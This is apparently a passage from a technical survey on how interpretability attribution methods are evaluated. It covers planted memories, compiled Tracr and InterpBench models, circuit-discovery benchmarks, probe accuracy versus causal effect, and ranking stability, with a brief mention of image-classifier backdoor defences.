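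There is also evidence that natural memories are harder to isolate. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the texts 128 times. When the repeated texts contained strings of random tokens, removing the neurons ranked highest by integrated gradients erased the memorised texts with little other damage. With ordinary stories, the same method erased less and did more harm to the models' general ability. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the models memorise natural text with the same components they use for language in general. INJ's definitions are natural sentences, but the frozen network cannot adapt to them, so planting probably separates memories from general ability more cleanly than pretraining does.

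They also tried to force a separation from the start, by letting repeated texts update only designated neurons and other texts update only the rest. Removing the designated neurons still hurt performance on other text, and hurt it more as training went on, because the rest of the network had come to rely on them. A neuron can therefore strongly affect behaviour that nobody planted in it.

In the main method, each repeated text has its own set of "sink" neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that text, while shared neurons learn from everything. Removing the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen texts, in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Some of the memorisation therefore remained in the shared neurons, and a tester who used the sinks as ground truth would penalise an attribution method for finding it.

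### Later tests with planted information

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information under conditions closer to pretraining. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all the weights in the model. The rest of the network could therefore adapt during planting, which INJ does not allow. When each group was assigned only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not store the details reliably. In INJ, 0.1% of the network was enough, but for one sentence rather than the details of about 200 people. The share of a network that a fact seems to need therefore depends heavily on how much other information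 has to be stored with it.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods and checked whether they changed the planted weights more than others. The AUC was 0.500 to 0.501 for two of them and 0.512 to 0.516 for the third, SimNPO, even though SimNPO removed most of the information from the models' answers. A simple method restricted to the planted weights reached about 0.91, which is high by construction. It also left fewer email addresses recoverable after further training than the other methods did. That seems to conflict with the result of Lee and colleagues, but the study had no control that applied the same simple method to random weights. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was just as resistant to recovery.

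*LACUNA* has tested where unlearning acts. It has not tested how well attribution methods rank units, though its models could be used for that too. The masks apply to single weights, so a tester would first have to decide how to label a neuron that has both planted and unplanted weights. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole neurons and attention heads. In early trials, models trained with these masks memorised about as well, and the masks would suit a test of neuron rankings better.

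*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general way to plant behaviour. During training, the network computes its output as usual, but a mask blocks the gradient during the backward pass so that each kind of data updates only the part of the network assigned to it. In one experiment, an image model learned to store the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its encoding and 5 to 9 in the other. Cloud and colleagues then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone, and it could not reconstruct 0 to 4. INJ has no such check that the planted information is absent elsewhere.

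The same paper shows that a planted unit can end up holding more than the information planted in it. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the running state. After training, that coordinate also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this absorption. It helps remove a capability when the labels are incomplete, but it complicates a test of rankings, because a method that gives this coordinate a high score for "Oregon" would be right even though nobody planted "Oregon" there.

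Backdoor attacks plant a behaviour without choosing which neurons carry it. An attacker trains an image classifier to give a certain label whenever a trigger, such as a small pattern, appears in the image. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) defines the backdoor neurons as those whose activations change most when the trigger is present, and measures how many of them each defence finds. The top of the ranking from RNP, an existing defence, matched these neurons well on two datasets but poorly on a third, TinyImageNet. The paper's own method did well on all three, but it works by reconstructing the same activation changes that define the backdoor neurons. A neuron can also react strongly to the trigger without affecting the label. The reference set is therefore itself a kind of attribution, and agreement with it is weaker evidence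 for a ranking than recall of neurons chosen in advance.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, between 0 and 256 times each, and trained matching models without the insertions. Nobody knows which neurons store these texts, so a ranking's recall can't be measured, but the models would improve DEL. DEL currently has no target for how much a model should forget, since a model that has never seen a passage still guesses some of its tokens. A matching model without the insertions would provide that target. Because the repeat counts are known, researchers could also test whether rankings get better as a text becomes more strongly memorised.

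None of these tests fixes the role of every unit, planted or not, which requires building the network's weights from a written program.

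## Compiled and semi-synthetic models with known mechanisms

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. Nobody trains the model, so its author knows what every part is for. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A RASP variable holds one value per word position. Operations on single positions become MLP blocks, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

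### From a program to weights

The paper's main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The second picks out, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the chosen positions. Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

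1. Trace the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation separately, here into one MLP block for `is_x` and one attention head for `frac_prevs`.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each runs after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own coordinates in the model's running state, which no other variable may use.
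6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model has a running state of 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input: the tokens, their positions and a constant. The other two hold the program's variables. For the input "x a c x" they end up as follows:

| Coordinate | Written by | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

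The first attention layer and the second MLP do nothing. They exist only because the architecture alternates the two kinds of layer.

These units are coordinates of the running state, not MLP neurons, but the compiler determines the neurons too. An MLP that maps one set of categories to another works as a lookup table. If it takes two inputs, its hidden layer encodes every pair of input values. A tester could therefore label the hidden neurons from the construction.

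### Scoring a ranking against the program

Let $C$ be the set of units in the known mechanism, $n$ the number of all units and $T_k$ the top $k$ of a ranking. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T_k\cap C|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T_k\cap C|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{|T_k\setminus C|}{n-|C|}$$

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as $k$ grows. The area under it (AUROC) is the AUC that Qian and colleagues used for planted facts.

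A ranking can have a high AUROC even when its top entries are all wrong. Suppose a model has 200 connections, 10 of them in the mechanism, and a ranking lists ten wrong connections before the ten right ones. Each right connection still outranks 180 of the 190 wrong ones, so the AUROC is about 0.95, but precision and recall at $k=10$ are both zero. When the mechanism is a small part of the network, precision at $k$ equal to the mechanism's size is more useful than AUROC.

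Even when the whole program is known, the tester has to decide what belongs in $C$. After the first MLP has run, `is_x` and the input coordinate for "x" contain the same information, so a score based on information alone would rank them equally, even though the program reads only `is_x` from then on. The constant coordinate is always 1, and MLPs can use it as a bias, so it may count as important under zero ablation but never under resampling.

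### Why compiled models are odd targets

In the example, the two unused layers output nothing, so ranking the four layers by the size of their output would put the two useful ones first. Plain activation, one of the weakest scores in the ablation tests, would therefore get a perfect AUROC. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in Tracr models are zero. Tracr models also have no superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has coordinates, so that several features share each coordinate. Superposition seems to be common in trained networks and is one of the main reasons their units are hard to interpret.

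Thurnherr and Scheurer (*TracrBench*, 2024) argue that compiled models are useful for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. A method that can interpret trained transformers should also work on these simpler ones, so failure is evidence against it. Lindner and colleagues also treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, but they acknowledge that a method might rely on properties that only trained models have.

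Attention is one place where a sound method could fail. Tracr multiplies its attention scores by 100 so that the softmax gives almost all the weight to the selected positions. A compiled head that selects a single position is therefore always saturated, and attribution patching will miss its queries and keys. Trained heads can also saturate, and AtP* corrects attribution patching for this failure.

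Writing RASP by hand is slow, which limited the supply of test models. Thurnherr and Scheurer collected 121 programs with their compiled transformers. GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest. They checked each program by comparing its output with that of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, then compiled it and repeated the comparison on the transformer. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest transformers have 2.7 million parameters.

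Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled models more natural by compressing the running state into fewer coordinates. They froze the other weights and trained a single compression matrix, with a penalty for changing any layer's output. The "x"-counting model kept its performance with 6 coordinates instead of 14. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. It now encoded the target position as a single number instead of using one coordinate per position. The program's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

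### Training a network to follow the program

InterpBench aims to combine natural weights with a known mechanism. Gupta and colleagues start from a Tracr model and train a new, somewhat larger transformer to imitate both its internal computation and its outputs. They match each attention head in the Tracr model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The new model has up to four heads per layer, so some of its heads are unmatched.

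Their method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), uses activation patching as a training signal. Take two inputs, $b$ and $s$. Let $\mathrm{Int}(M,b,s,V)$ be the output of model $M$ on $b$ when component $V$ has the activation it would have on $s$. With $M^H$ as the Tracr model, $M^L$ as the new model and $y_b$ as the correct answer for $b$, training minimises three losses:

- **Matching.** Patch a component $V$ of the Tracr model and its partner $\Pi(V)$ in the new one. The outputs $\mathrm{Int}(M^H,b,s,V)$ and $\mathrm{Int}(M^L,b,s,\Pi(V))$ should agree.
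- **Strictness.** Patch a component $U$ that has no partner. The output $\mathrm{Int}(M^L,b,s,U)$ should still be $y_b$.
- **Behaviour.** With nothing patched, the output should be $y_b$.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training (IIT), lacked the strictness loss. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ in one component, and the new model has two spare components that add $x$ and $-x$. Their contributions cancel, so the model's answers are right, even when the main component is patched. But patching one spare component alone changes the answer, so an attribution method that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong because the component is labeled as spare. Gupta and colleagues found spare components with large effects in IIT models. In the 16 SIIT models they evaluated, patching spare components changed almost no outputs. They also show a weight histogram for one SIIT model, and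 its weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model.

The strictness loss does not stop a spare component from adding a constant. In one of the 16 models, patching spare components or setting them to their means changed no outputs, but zeroing the median spare component changed 75% of them. In another model, patching the components of the known mechanism changed every output, but zeroing them changed none, while zeroing one of the spare components changed 10%. Ranking that model's components by exact zero ablation would therefore put a spare component first.

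Training also patches spare components one at a time. When Gupta and colleagues ablated all of them together, accuracy dropped sharply in some of the models that output numbers. They note that the drop may come from pushing the activations far outside their normal range. It could also mean that some spare components matter in combination.

### How discovery methods scored

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 models. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting those whose removal does little damage. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching applied to connections, and EAP-IG averages the slope over several points instead of using one. The other two methods are versions of Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over either components or connections.

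ACDC did best, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. It clearly beat the component version of Subnetwork Probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), although an earlier comparison on hand-analysed circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models and suspect that training to 100% accuracy under patching caused them. If so, plain gradient methods do worse on InterpBench than they would on ordinary models.

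*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran the five methods on 16 models, one of them new. The table gives AUROC over connections, then median precision and recall when each method may return no more connections than the known mechanism has. The last column is the average CMD, the faithfulness error from MIB (lower is better).

| Method | AUROC, mean | AUROC, median | Precision | Recall | CMD |
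|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork Probing, connections | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

The best methods have nearly perfect AUROC, but at the correct circuit size they find only a little over half of the true connections. The order of the top two is also unsettled, since EAP-IG had the highest median when Tan and colleagues computed AUROC from ten fixed circuit sizes instead of all thresholds.

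Plain EAP has a good median but a much lower mean, which suggests that it fails badly on a few models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on ten InterpBench tasks. Circuits from EAP gave the full model's answer 26% of the time on one task and 59% on another, but at least 95% on the other eight. EAP-IG stayed above 99% on all ten. For a user with a single model, the risk that EAP fails badly matters more than the small difference in medians.

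The methods rank differently in the CMD column than in the AUROC columns. This is possible because a set of connections can reproduce a model's answers without being the set that the model uses. The learned mask over connections is second best at preserving behaviour but second worst at separating true connections from false ones. EAP is the worst of the five at preserving behaviour, yet it separates the connections better than either learned mask.

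### Extending the benchmark

Tan and colleagues wanted more models for training a graph neural network to predict the mechanisms of models it has never seen. (The network's median AUROC was 0.945, below ACDC and both versions of EAP.) They applied SIIT to 30 programs from TracrBench and checked whether each trained transformer, reloaded from its saved weights, reproduced its program on new inputs. Eight passed, 21 failed, and one program did not compile within the time limit.

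This is a poor yield for a method meant to produce ground truth, and it probably biases the benchmark towards programs that are easy to train into a network. InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Of its 86 models, 85 come from RASP programs and one follows a simplified version of a published circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of the 86 because their mechanisms, at the level that the benchmark scores, were identical to those of eight others, so an average over all 86 would count a few mechanisms many times. They set aside one more because the released model was defective.

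### What the ground truth covers

SIIT patches whole heads and whole MLPs, so it controls the roles of only those units. In the model for indirect objects, each step of the mechanism corresponds to an entire layer.

The labels for connections are less certain, because they come from the program's graph and training never patches connections individually. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the listed connections could leave out contributions that the true components make. To reproduce the mechanism exactly, they had to keep every outgoing connection of every true component, which raised the number of connections from 20 to 127 on one task and from 30 to 587 on another. So when a method reports an unlisted connection leaving a true component, the AUROC counts it as an error, even though the connection may be part of the mechanism.

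Single neurons have no labels. InterpBench's MLPs have four times as many neurons as the running state has coordinates, so in a model with 64 coordinates, the label "in the mechanism" covers all 256 neurons of an MLP. The MLP's part in the mechanism could depend on one of those neurons or on all of them. The label "not in the mechanism" is more informative but not conclusive, because two neurons in an MLP outside the mechanism could cancel each other, like the $x$ and $-x$ above, and each would then have an effect when patched alone.

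The labels would allow a coarse test of whether a neuron ranking places neurons from the true MLPs above neurons from the spare ones. A method could pass by picking the right layers and ordering the neurons within them at random, so the test would measure only the choice of layers, which a layer-matched control factors out.

Gupta et al., Tan et al. and Geng et al. all score components or connections. Tan et al. leave graphs of single neurons to future work because even a fairly small language model can have billions of connections between neurons. They mention one method that returns circuits of neurons, CircuitLasso, but did not include it in their comparison. The planted neurons of INJ therefore remain the more direct test of a neuron ranking. The original Tracr models could provide neuron labels through their lookup tables, but only in networks where most activations are zero.

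### Does faithfulness favour the known mechanism?

Researchers can also use known mechanisms to test the scores they rely on when they have no ground truth. Geng and colleagues altered the known circuits of ten InterpBench tasks by replacing $k$ connections in each circuit with $k$ from outside it. They replaced between one connection and 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each level. They did not use a discovery method, so any error comes from the score itself.

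Every circuit received two scores. Faithfulness was the negative KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, measured on 100 prompts with the excluded connections resampled, set to their means or set to zero. The second score, $Q$, was the standard against which faithfulness was compared. It measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, always with the excluded connections resampled. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ has the higher faithfulness.

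The table shows the share of misranked pairs for five of the ten tasks. Each cell gives the result for resampled, mean and zero ablation.

| Task | Two altered circuits | Known circuit and an altered one |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 4.5% / 9.9% / 18.2% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 2 | 0.7% / 1.1% / 25.1% | 1.7% / 1.1% / 36.7% |
| 25 | 16.3% / 21.6% / 48.1% | 9.3% / 12.7% / 37.3% |
| 93 | 1.2% / 1.9% / 70.1% | 1.1% / 0% / 71.7% |
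| 111 | 3.0% / 7.7% / 70.2% | 5.0% / 15.6% / 77.2% |

On task 97, faithfulness always scored the known circuit above the altered ones, but it ranked some altered circuits in the wrong order. On tasks 93 and 111, faithfulness under zero ablation did worse than chance. The altered circuits that scored above the known one gave the model's answer less often, by an average of 61 percentage points on task 93 and 5 on task 111.

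Under resampling, most of the errors were small. Across the ten tasks, the median misranked pair of altered circuits differed by about half a point in $Q$, and roughly a quarter differed by 5 points or more. Under zero ablation, the median was 14 points. Circuits returned by discovery methods were even closer together. On InterpBench, resampled faithfulness misranked 2.5% to 16.2% of pairs of these circuits, depending on the method, with average losses below 0.4 points. On four tasks with ordinary language models, it misranked 13.2% to 24.4%, with average losses between 0.9 and 2 points.

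The comparison between ablation values is not quite fair, because $Q$ uses resampling. Part of the rise from 4.5% to 18.2% on task 97 may occur only because zero ablation and resampling disagree. $Q$ also measures behaviour rather than closeness to the mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, though it roughly tracks the mechanism. On task 97, average $Q$ fell from 97% after one swap to 54% after a tenth of the connections had been swapped and 8% after three quarters. A cleaner test would use the number of swaps as the standard instead of $Q$. The comparisons with the known circuit on task 93 come close to such a test, and they are the strongest evidence against zero ablation here.

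Geng and colleagues blame the replacement signals, which put the kept components in a state that never occurs in the full model. A circuit can then score higher because it tolerates those signals well. To test this, they restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections in 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods, trying up to 50 random choices of connections per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one choice ranked the better circuit higher, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. This supports their explanation, but restored signals can also supply information that the circuit would not have computed, so scores obtained this way aren't a better measure of faithfulness.

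## Agreement, stability and probe accuracy as substitutes for ground truth

Researchers who have no planted ground truth often use easier checks: whether different methods choose the same neurons, whether a classifier can predict a property from the chosen neurons, and whether the ranking stays the same on new data. None of these checks tests whether the model's output depends on the neurons.

### Letting the methods vote

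Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six methods that rank neurons by their relation to a linguistic concept, such as plural nouns. Their neurons are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three 12-layer language models. Each method compares activations on words that have the concept with activations on words that don't:

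- **Probeless** takes the difference between the two mean activations.
- **IoU** counts the words on which the neuron exceeds a threshold and the concept is present, and divides by the number on which at least one of these holds.
- **Lasso, Ridge and LCA** train a linear classifier to detect the concept and rank neurons by the size of their weights. Lasso's penalty leaves few non-zero weights, Ridge's spreads weight over correlated neurons, and LCA uses both penalties.
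- **Gaussian** fits a normal distribution to the activations and adds neurons one at a time, always taking the one that most improves its predictions.

Let $S_m$ be the top $s$ neurons of method $m$, and $M$ the number of methods. The simpler of the two voting scores is a method's average overlap with the others:

$$o(m,m')=\frac{|S_m\cap S_{m'}|}{|S_m\cup S_{m'}|},\qquad \text{AvgOverlap}_m=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}o(m,m')$$

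The other score, NeuronVote, also uses the order of the neurons in each ranking. Each of the other methods scores every neuron in its top $s$ as $s$ minus the neuron's position. The $s$ neurons with the highest total scores form a consensus set, and NeuronVote is the overlap between $S_m$ and that set. Fan and colleagues averaged over $s$ = 10, 30 and 50. The table gives their results for part-of-speech concepts.

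| Method | AvgOverlap, BERT | NeuronVote, BERT | NeuronVote, BERT, last layer | NeuronVote, RoBERTa, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.515 | 0.580 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 | 0.391 | 0.380 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.395 | 0.350 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.360 | 0.510 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.348 | 0.275 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.017 |

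Across three sets of concepts, three models and three layers, Probeless has the highest NeuronVote in 23 of 27 cases. LCA narrowly beats it in the first layer of BERT on parts of speech.

Methods that share a bias will raise each other's agreement scores, and three of the six methods train the same kind of classifier with different penalties. The scores are also easy to manipulate. Adding two exact copies of Gaussian, the method in last place, to the comparison would raise its AvgOverlap from 0.086 to 0.35. No other method could then exceed 0.32, so Gaussian would rank first.

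Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the result. They exclude each method from the vote on itself and publish the overlap between every pair of methods so that readers can spot a lobby. The overlaps are partly reassuring, because the most similar methods don't always overlap the most. Probeless overlaps with LCA by up to 66%, although it trains no classifier, while Ridge never overlaps with another method by more than 29%. Probeless and IoU, which both work directly from activation statistics, overlap by at most 30%. But Lasso and Ridge still vote when LCA is tested, so excluding whole families of methods would be a stricter check.

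A more basic problem is that none of the six methods uses the model's output. A neuron that marks plural nouns perfectly but has no effect on any prediction could get votes from all of them. Their agreement is therefore evidence that a neuron encodes a concept, but not that the model uses it.

Methods that do use the output can still disagree with each other. In the three-unit network, some rank $a$ and $b$ first and others rank $c$ first, so the result of a vote depends on which methods are included. Poor methods can also agree more closely than good ones. Eswar and colleagues measured overlap at the 30% deletion rate in Llama-3.1-8B. On attention rows, it averaged about 0.72 among three poor methods (weight magnitude, Wanda and mean activation) and 0.63 to 0.68 among the better ones (LRP, IG and their consensus), even though the consensus is built from the other two. On MLP rows, the overlap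 among the poor methods was only 0.44.

Researchers still use votes to choose neurons. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) looks for emotion-sensitive neurons in a vision-language model by combining four rankings with a points system of this kind. It then chooses how many neurons to keep, between 32 and 512, based on the accuracy of a classifier trained only on those neurons.

### Reading a property from the top neurons

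Researchers call such a classifier a **probe**. To judge a ranking, a tester trains a probe on the activations of the top $k$ neurons and measures how well the probe predicts the property on held-out data. The feature-selection test of conductance on image filters worked the same way.

High probe accuracy is weak evidence that a neuron ranking is good, because random neurons often achieve it too. In BERT, Fan and colleagues' probes reached 92% accuracy with 30 neurons from Probeless, 95% with 30 from Ridge and 81% with 30 random ones. With 100 neurons, the accuracies were 96%, 98% and 92%. Ridge had the highest accuracy but was only fourth on AvgOverlap. Its accuracy was probably highest because its ranking comes from a linear classifier much like the probe.

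Random neurons do well because weak signals add up. Suppose a neuron's average activation differs between two classes by a tenth of its standard deviation. Given one example from each class, we can use that neuron's activation to tell them apart 53% of the time. With 300 such neurons, this rises to 89% if the noise in different neurons is normal and independent. The choice of neurons therefore matters mainly when $k$ is small.

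Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the quality of a ranking from the quality of the probe by pairing each of two probes, one linear and one Gaussian, with each of seven rankings. Three of the rankings came from the linear probe, the Gaussian probe and Probeless, a method the paper introduced. Another three were the same rankings reversed, and the last was random. The experiments used the 768 coordinates of three layers of multilingual BERT, and covered 156 combinations of layer, language and grammatical attribute, with nine languages and attributes such as tense and gender.

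In almost half of the combinations, all three proper rankings beat the random one, which beat all three reversed ones. In the others, the choice of probe could affect accuracy more than the ranking did. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with neurons from a random or even reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best neurons, and sometimes the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. Researchers usually test each ranking with the probe that produced it, which would make these differences look like differences between the rankings.

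Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this by selectivity, a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy when each word has a fixed random label. When the sets of neurons were large enough, the linear probe was always more selective than the Gaussian probe.

Using one probe for all rankings removes this confusion. The linear probe did better on the Gaussian ranking than on its own ranking with small sets of neurons, but worse with larger sets. It usually did worse on the Probeless ranking than on either of these.

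### Encoded but not used

Antverg and Belinkov then asked which rankings find neurons that the model uses. Ablation told them little, since they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the output in most cases. They had not masked any words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it had already been given. They therefore shifted the top-ranked neurons towards another value of the attribute:

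$$h_j \leftarrow h_j+\alpha_j\big(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\big)$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is neuron $j$'s mean activation on words with the value $z$, such as present tense. The step size $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top neuron to 0 for the last. The shift succeeds if the model outputs the same word with a different value, such as "made" for "makes".

The order of the methods changed. For Spanish number in layer 12, the shift succeeded on 40% of predictions with 80 neurons from the Probeless ranking, 23% with 150 from the linear ranking and 16% with 140 from the Gaussian ranking. Across nine settings in English and Spanish, the linear ranking beat the Gaussian ranking in eight. Probeless beat the linear ranking in five and never needed more neurons.

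Probeless has a built-in advantage here because it ranks neurons by the difference in means, which also sets the size of the shift. It therefore selects the neurons that the intervention moves furthest. The comparison between the linear and Gaussian rankings is less affected by this problem and supports the main conclusion that the best neurons for a probe need not be the ones the model relies on.

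*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in four language models answering medical questions. The study ranked the MLP neurons of one layer by how well each separated correct from hallucinated answers. Probes on the top-ranked neurons beat probes on random ones mainly when they used fewer than about 50 neurons, and the advantage was gone by about 300. In BioMistral-7B, a probe on 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.769 for a probe on the whole layer.

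Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, and steering random neurons changed it by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero, and none of the 16 comparisons by model and dataset was significant. However, the selected neurons appear to have been chosen by the size of their contribution to the layer's output rather than by how well they separated the answers, so the experiment doesn't directly test the ranking that did well on the probe.

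The 2026 paper *Decodability is Not Causality* compares the two kinds of ranking more directly, using sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. It ranks the features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by their alignment with a true/false probe and by the gradient of the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlap by about 12%. Ablating features ranked highly in both flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features ranked highly only by probe alignment and 1% for random features.

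Low probe accuracy can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at some image positions changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. In the last layer, probes easily read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the model's count.

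### What a stable ranking proves

To measure stability, a tester scores the units on two separate samples of data and computes Spearman's rank correlation between the results, or the overlap between the two top-$k$ sets. Suppose unit $j$ has the true effect $t_j$, and its score on a random sample $D$ is $s_j(D)$, with mean $\mu_j$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s_j(D)-t_j)^2\big]=(\mu_j-t_j)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(s_j(D)\big)$$

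Stability concerns only the second term. Weight magnitude doesn't depend on the data, so its ranking is stable regardless of how the units affect the output. Mean activation does depend on the data, but it converges quickly and ignores everything after the unit. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, the most stable selectors were among the worst.

A method that does use the output can also repeat the same mistake on every sample. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compares conductance with the score behind EAP-IG, which multiplies a component's total change by its average slope along the path. Suppose two components add $y^2$ and $0.8z$ to the output, and that $y=\alpha^2$ and $z=\alpha$ as the input moves from baseline to actual value. Their true contributions are 1 and 0.8, which conductance gives exactly. The EAP-IG score is $\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha\approx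 0.67$ for the first and 0.8 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order, and more data of the same kind would not correct this.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance orders components correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches like these. They also drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the circuits found from each sample in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Circuits chosen by conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those chosen by EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness. The proof is a better argument for conductance than the stability result, but it covers only additive outputs. The experiments also rank connections rather than neurons.

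### What an unstable ranking proves

Poor stability is more informative because it limits how accurate a ranking can be. If scores from two halves of the data correlate at $r$, and their errors are independent, neither set of scores can correlate with the underlying effects at more than about $\sqrt r$.

Even exact ablation can produce unreliable neuron rankings. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured the loss on its worked solutions to maths problems. The split-half rank correlation was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. At 0.059, even an attribution method that recovered the underlying effects perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.24 with these measurements.

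The median single-neuron effect was $2.4\times10^{-5}$, below the $10^{-4}$ that Mishra estimates for numerical rounding. Mishra also reports that single-neuron effects cancel. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the single-neuron effects summed to a negative number, although removing the whole group usually raised the loss. Rounding could also produce this pattern. If every single-neuron effect is measured against the same intact run, any error in that run is counted 100 times in the sum.

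The top of a ranking can be stable even when the correlation is near zero. If the same 1% of neurons came first in both halves and the rest were in random order, Spearman's correlation would be only about 0.03. A tester who cares about the top neurons should also report the overlap between top-$k$ sets.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this overlap for circuits of connections in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap was 0.56 when they redrew the prompts with replacement, 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, though the last figure leaves out one of the three tasks and so isn't fully comparable. They tentatively suggest 0.8 over at least 100 redraws as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. That threshold is much harder to meet for small circuits, since replacing one connection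 out of 7 lowers the overlap to 0.75, while replacing one out of 100 lowers it only to 0.98. The Llama circuits in their comparison of settings had between 3 and 33 connections.

Scores also vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half its mean, and the standard deviation of its attribution patching score often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. Averaging doesn't remove differences caused by a method's settings. On one task, two versions of EAP-IG that differed in how they combined scores and in which replacement activations they used returned circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common.

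Instability can also reflect a real difference in how the model handles its inputs. Wu and colleagues found that subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small fell into two groups of sentence templates, whose circuits had almost no overlap. A method that returned the same circuit for both groups would look more stable but describe the model less accurately. But a circuit can still work on another variant of a task when the two variants' circuits overlap little. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested each variant's circuit on the other variant in 136 pairs, and both circuits failed in only seven.

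*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a way to guarantee stability by repeating the search on random subsets of the data and leaving out components on which the results are too inconsistent. The resulting circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. The proof covers only the consistency of the search, so ablation is still needed to test whether the model uses the components in the circuit.
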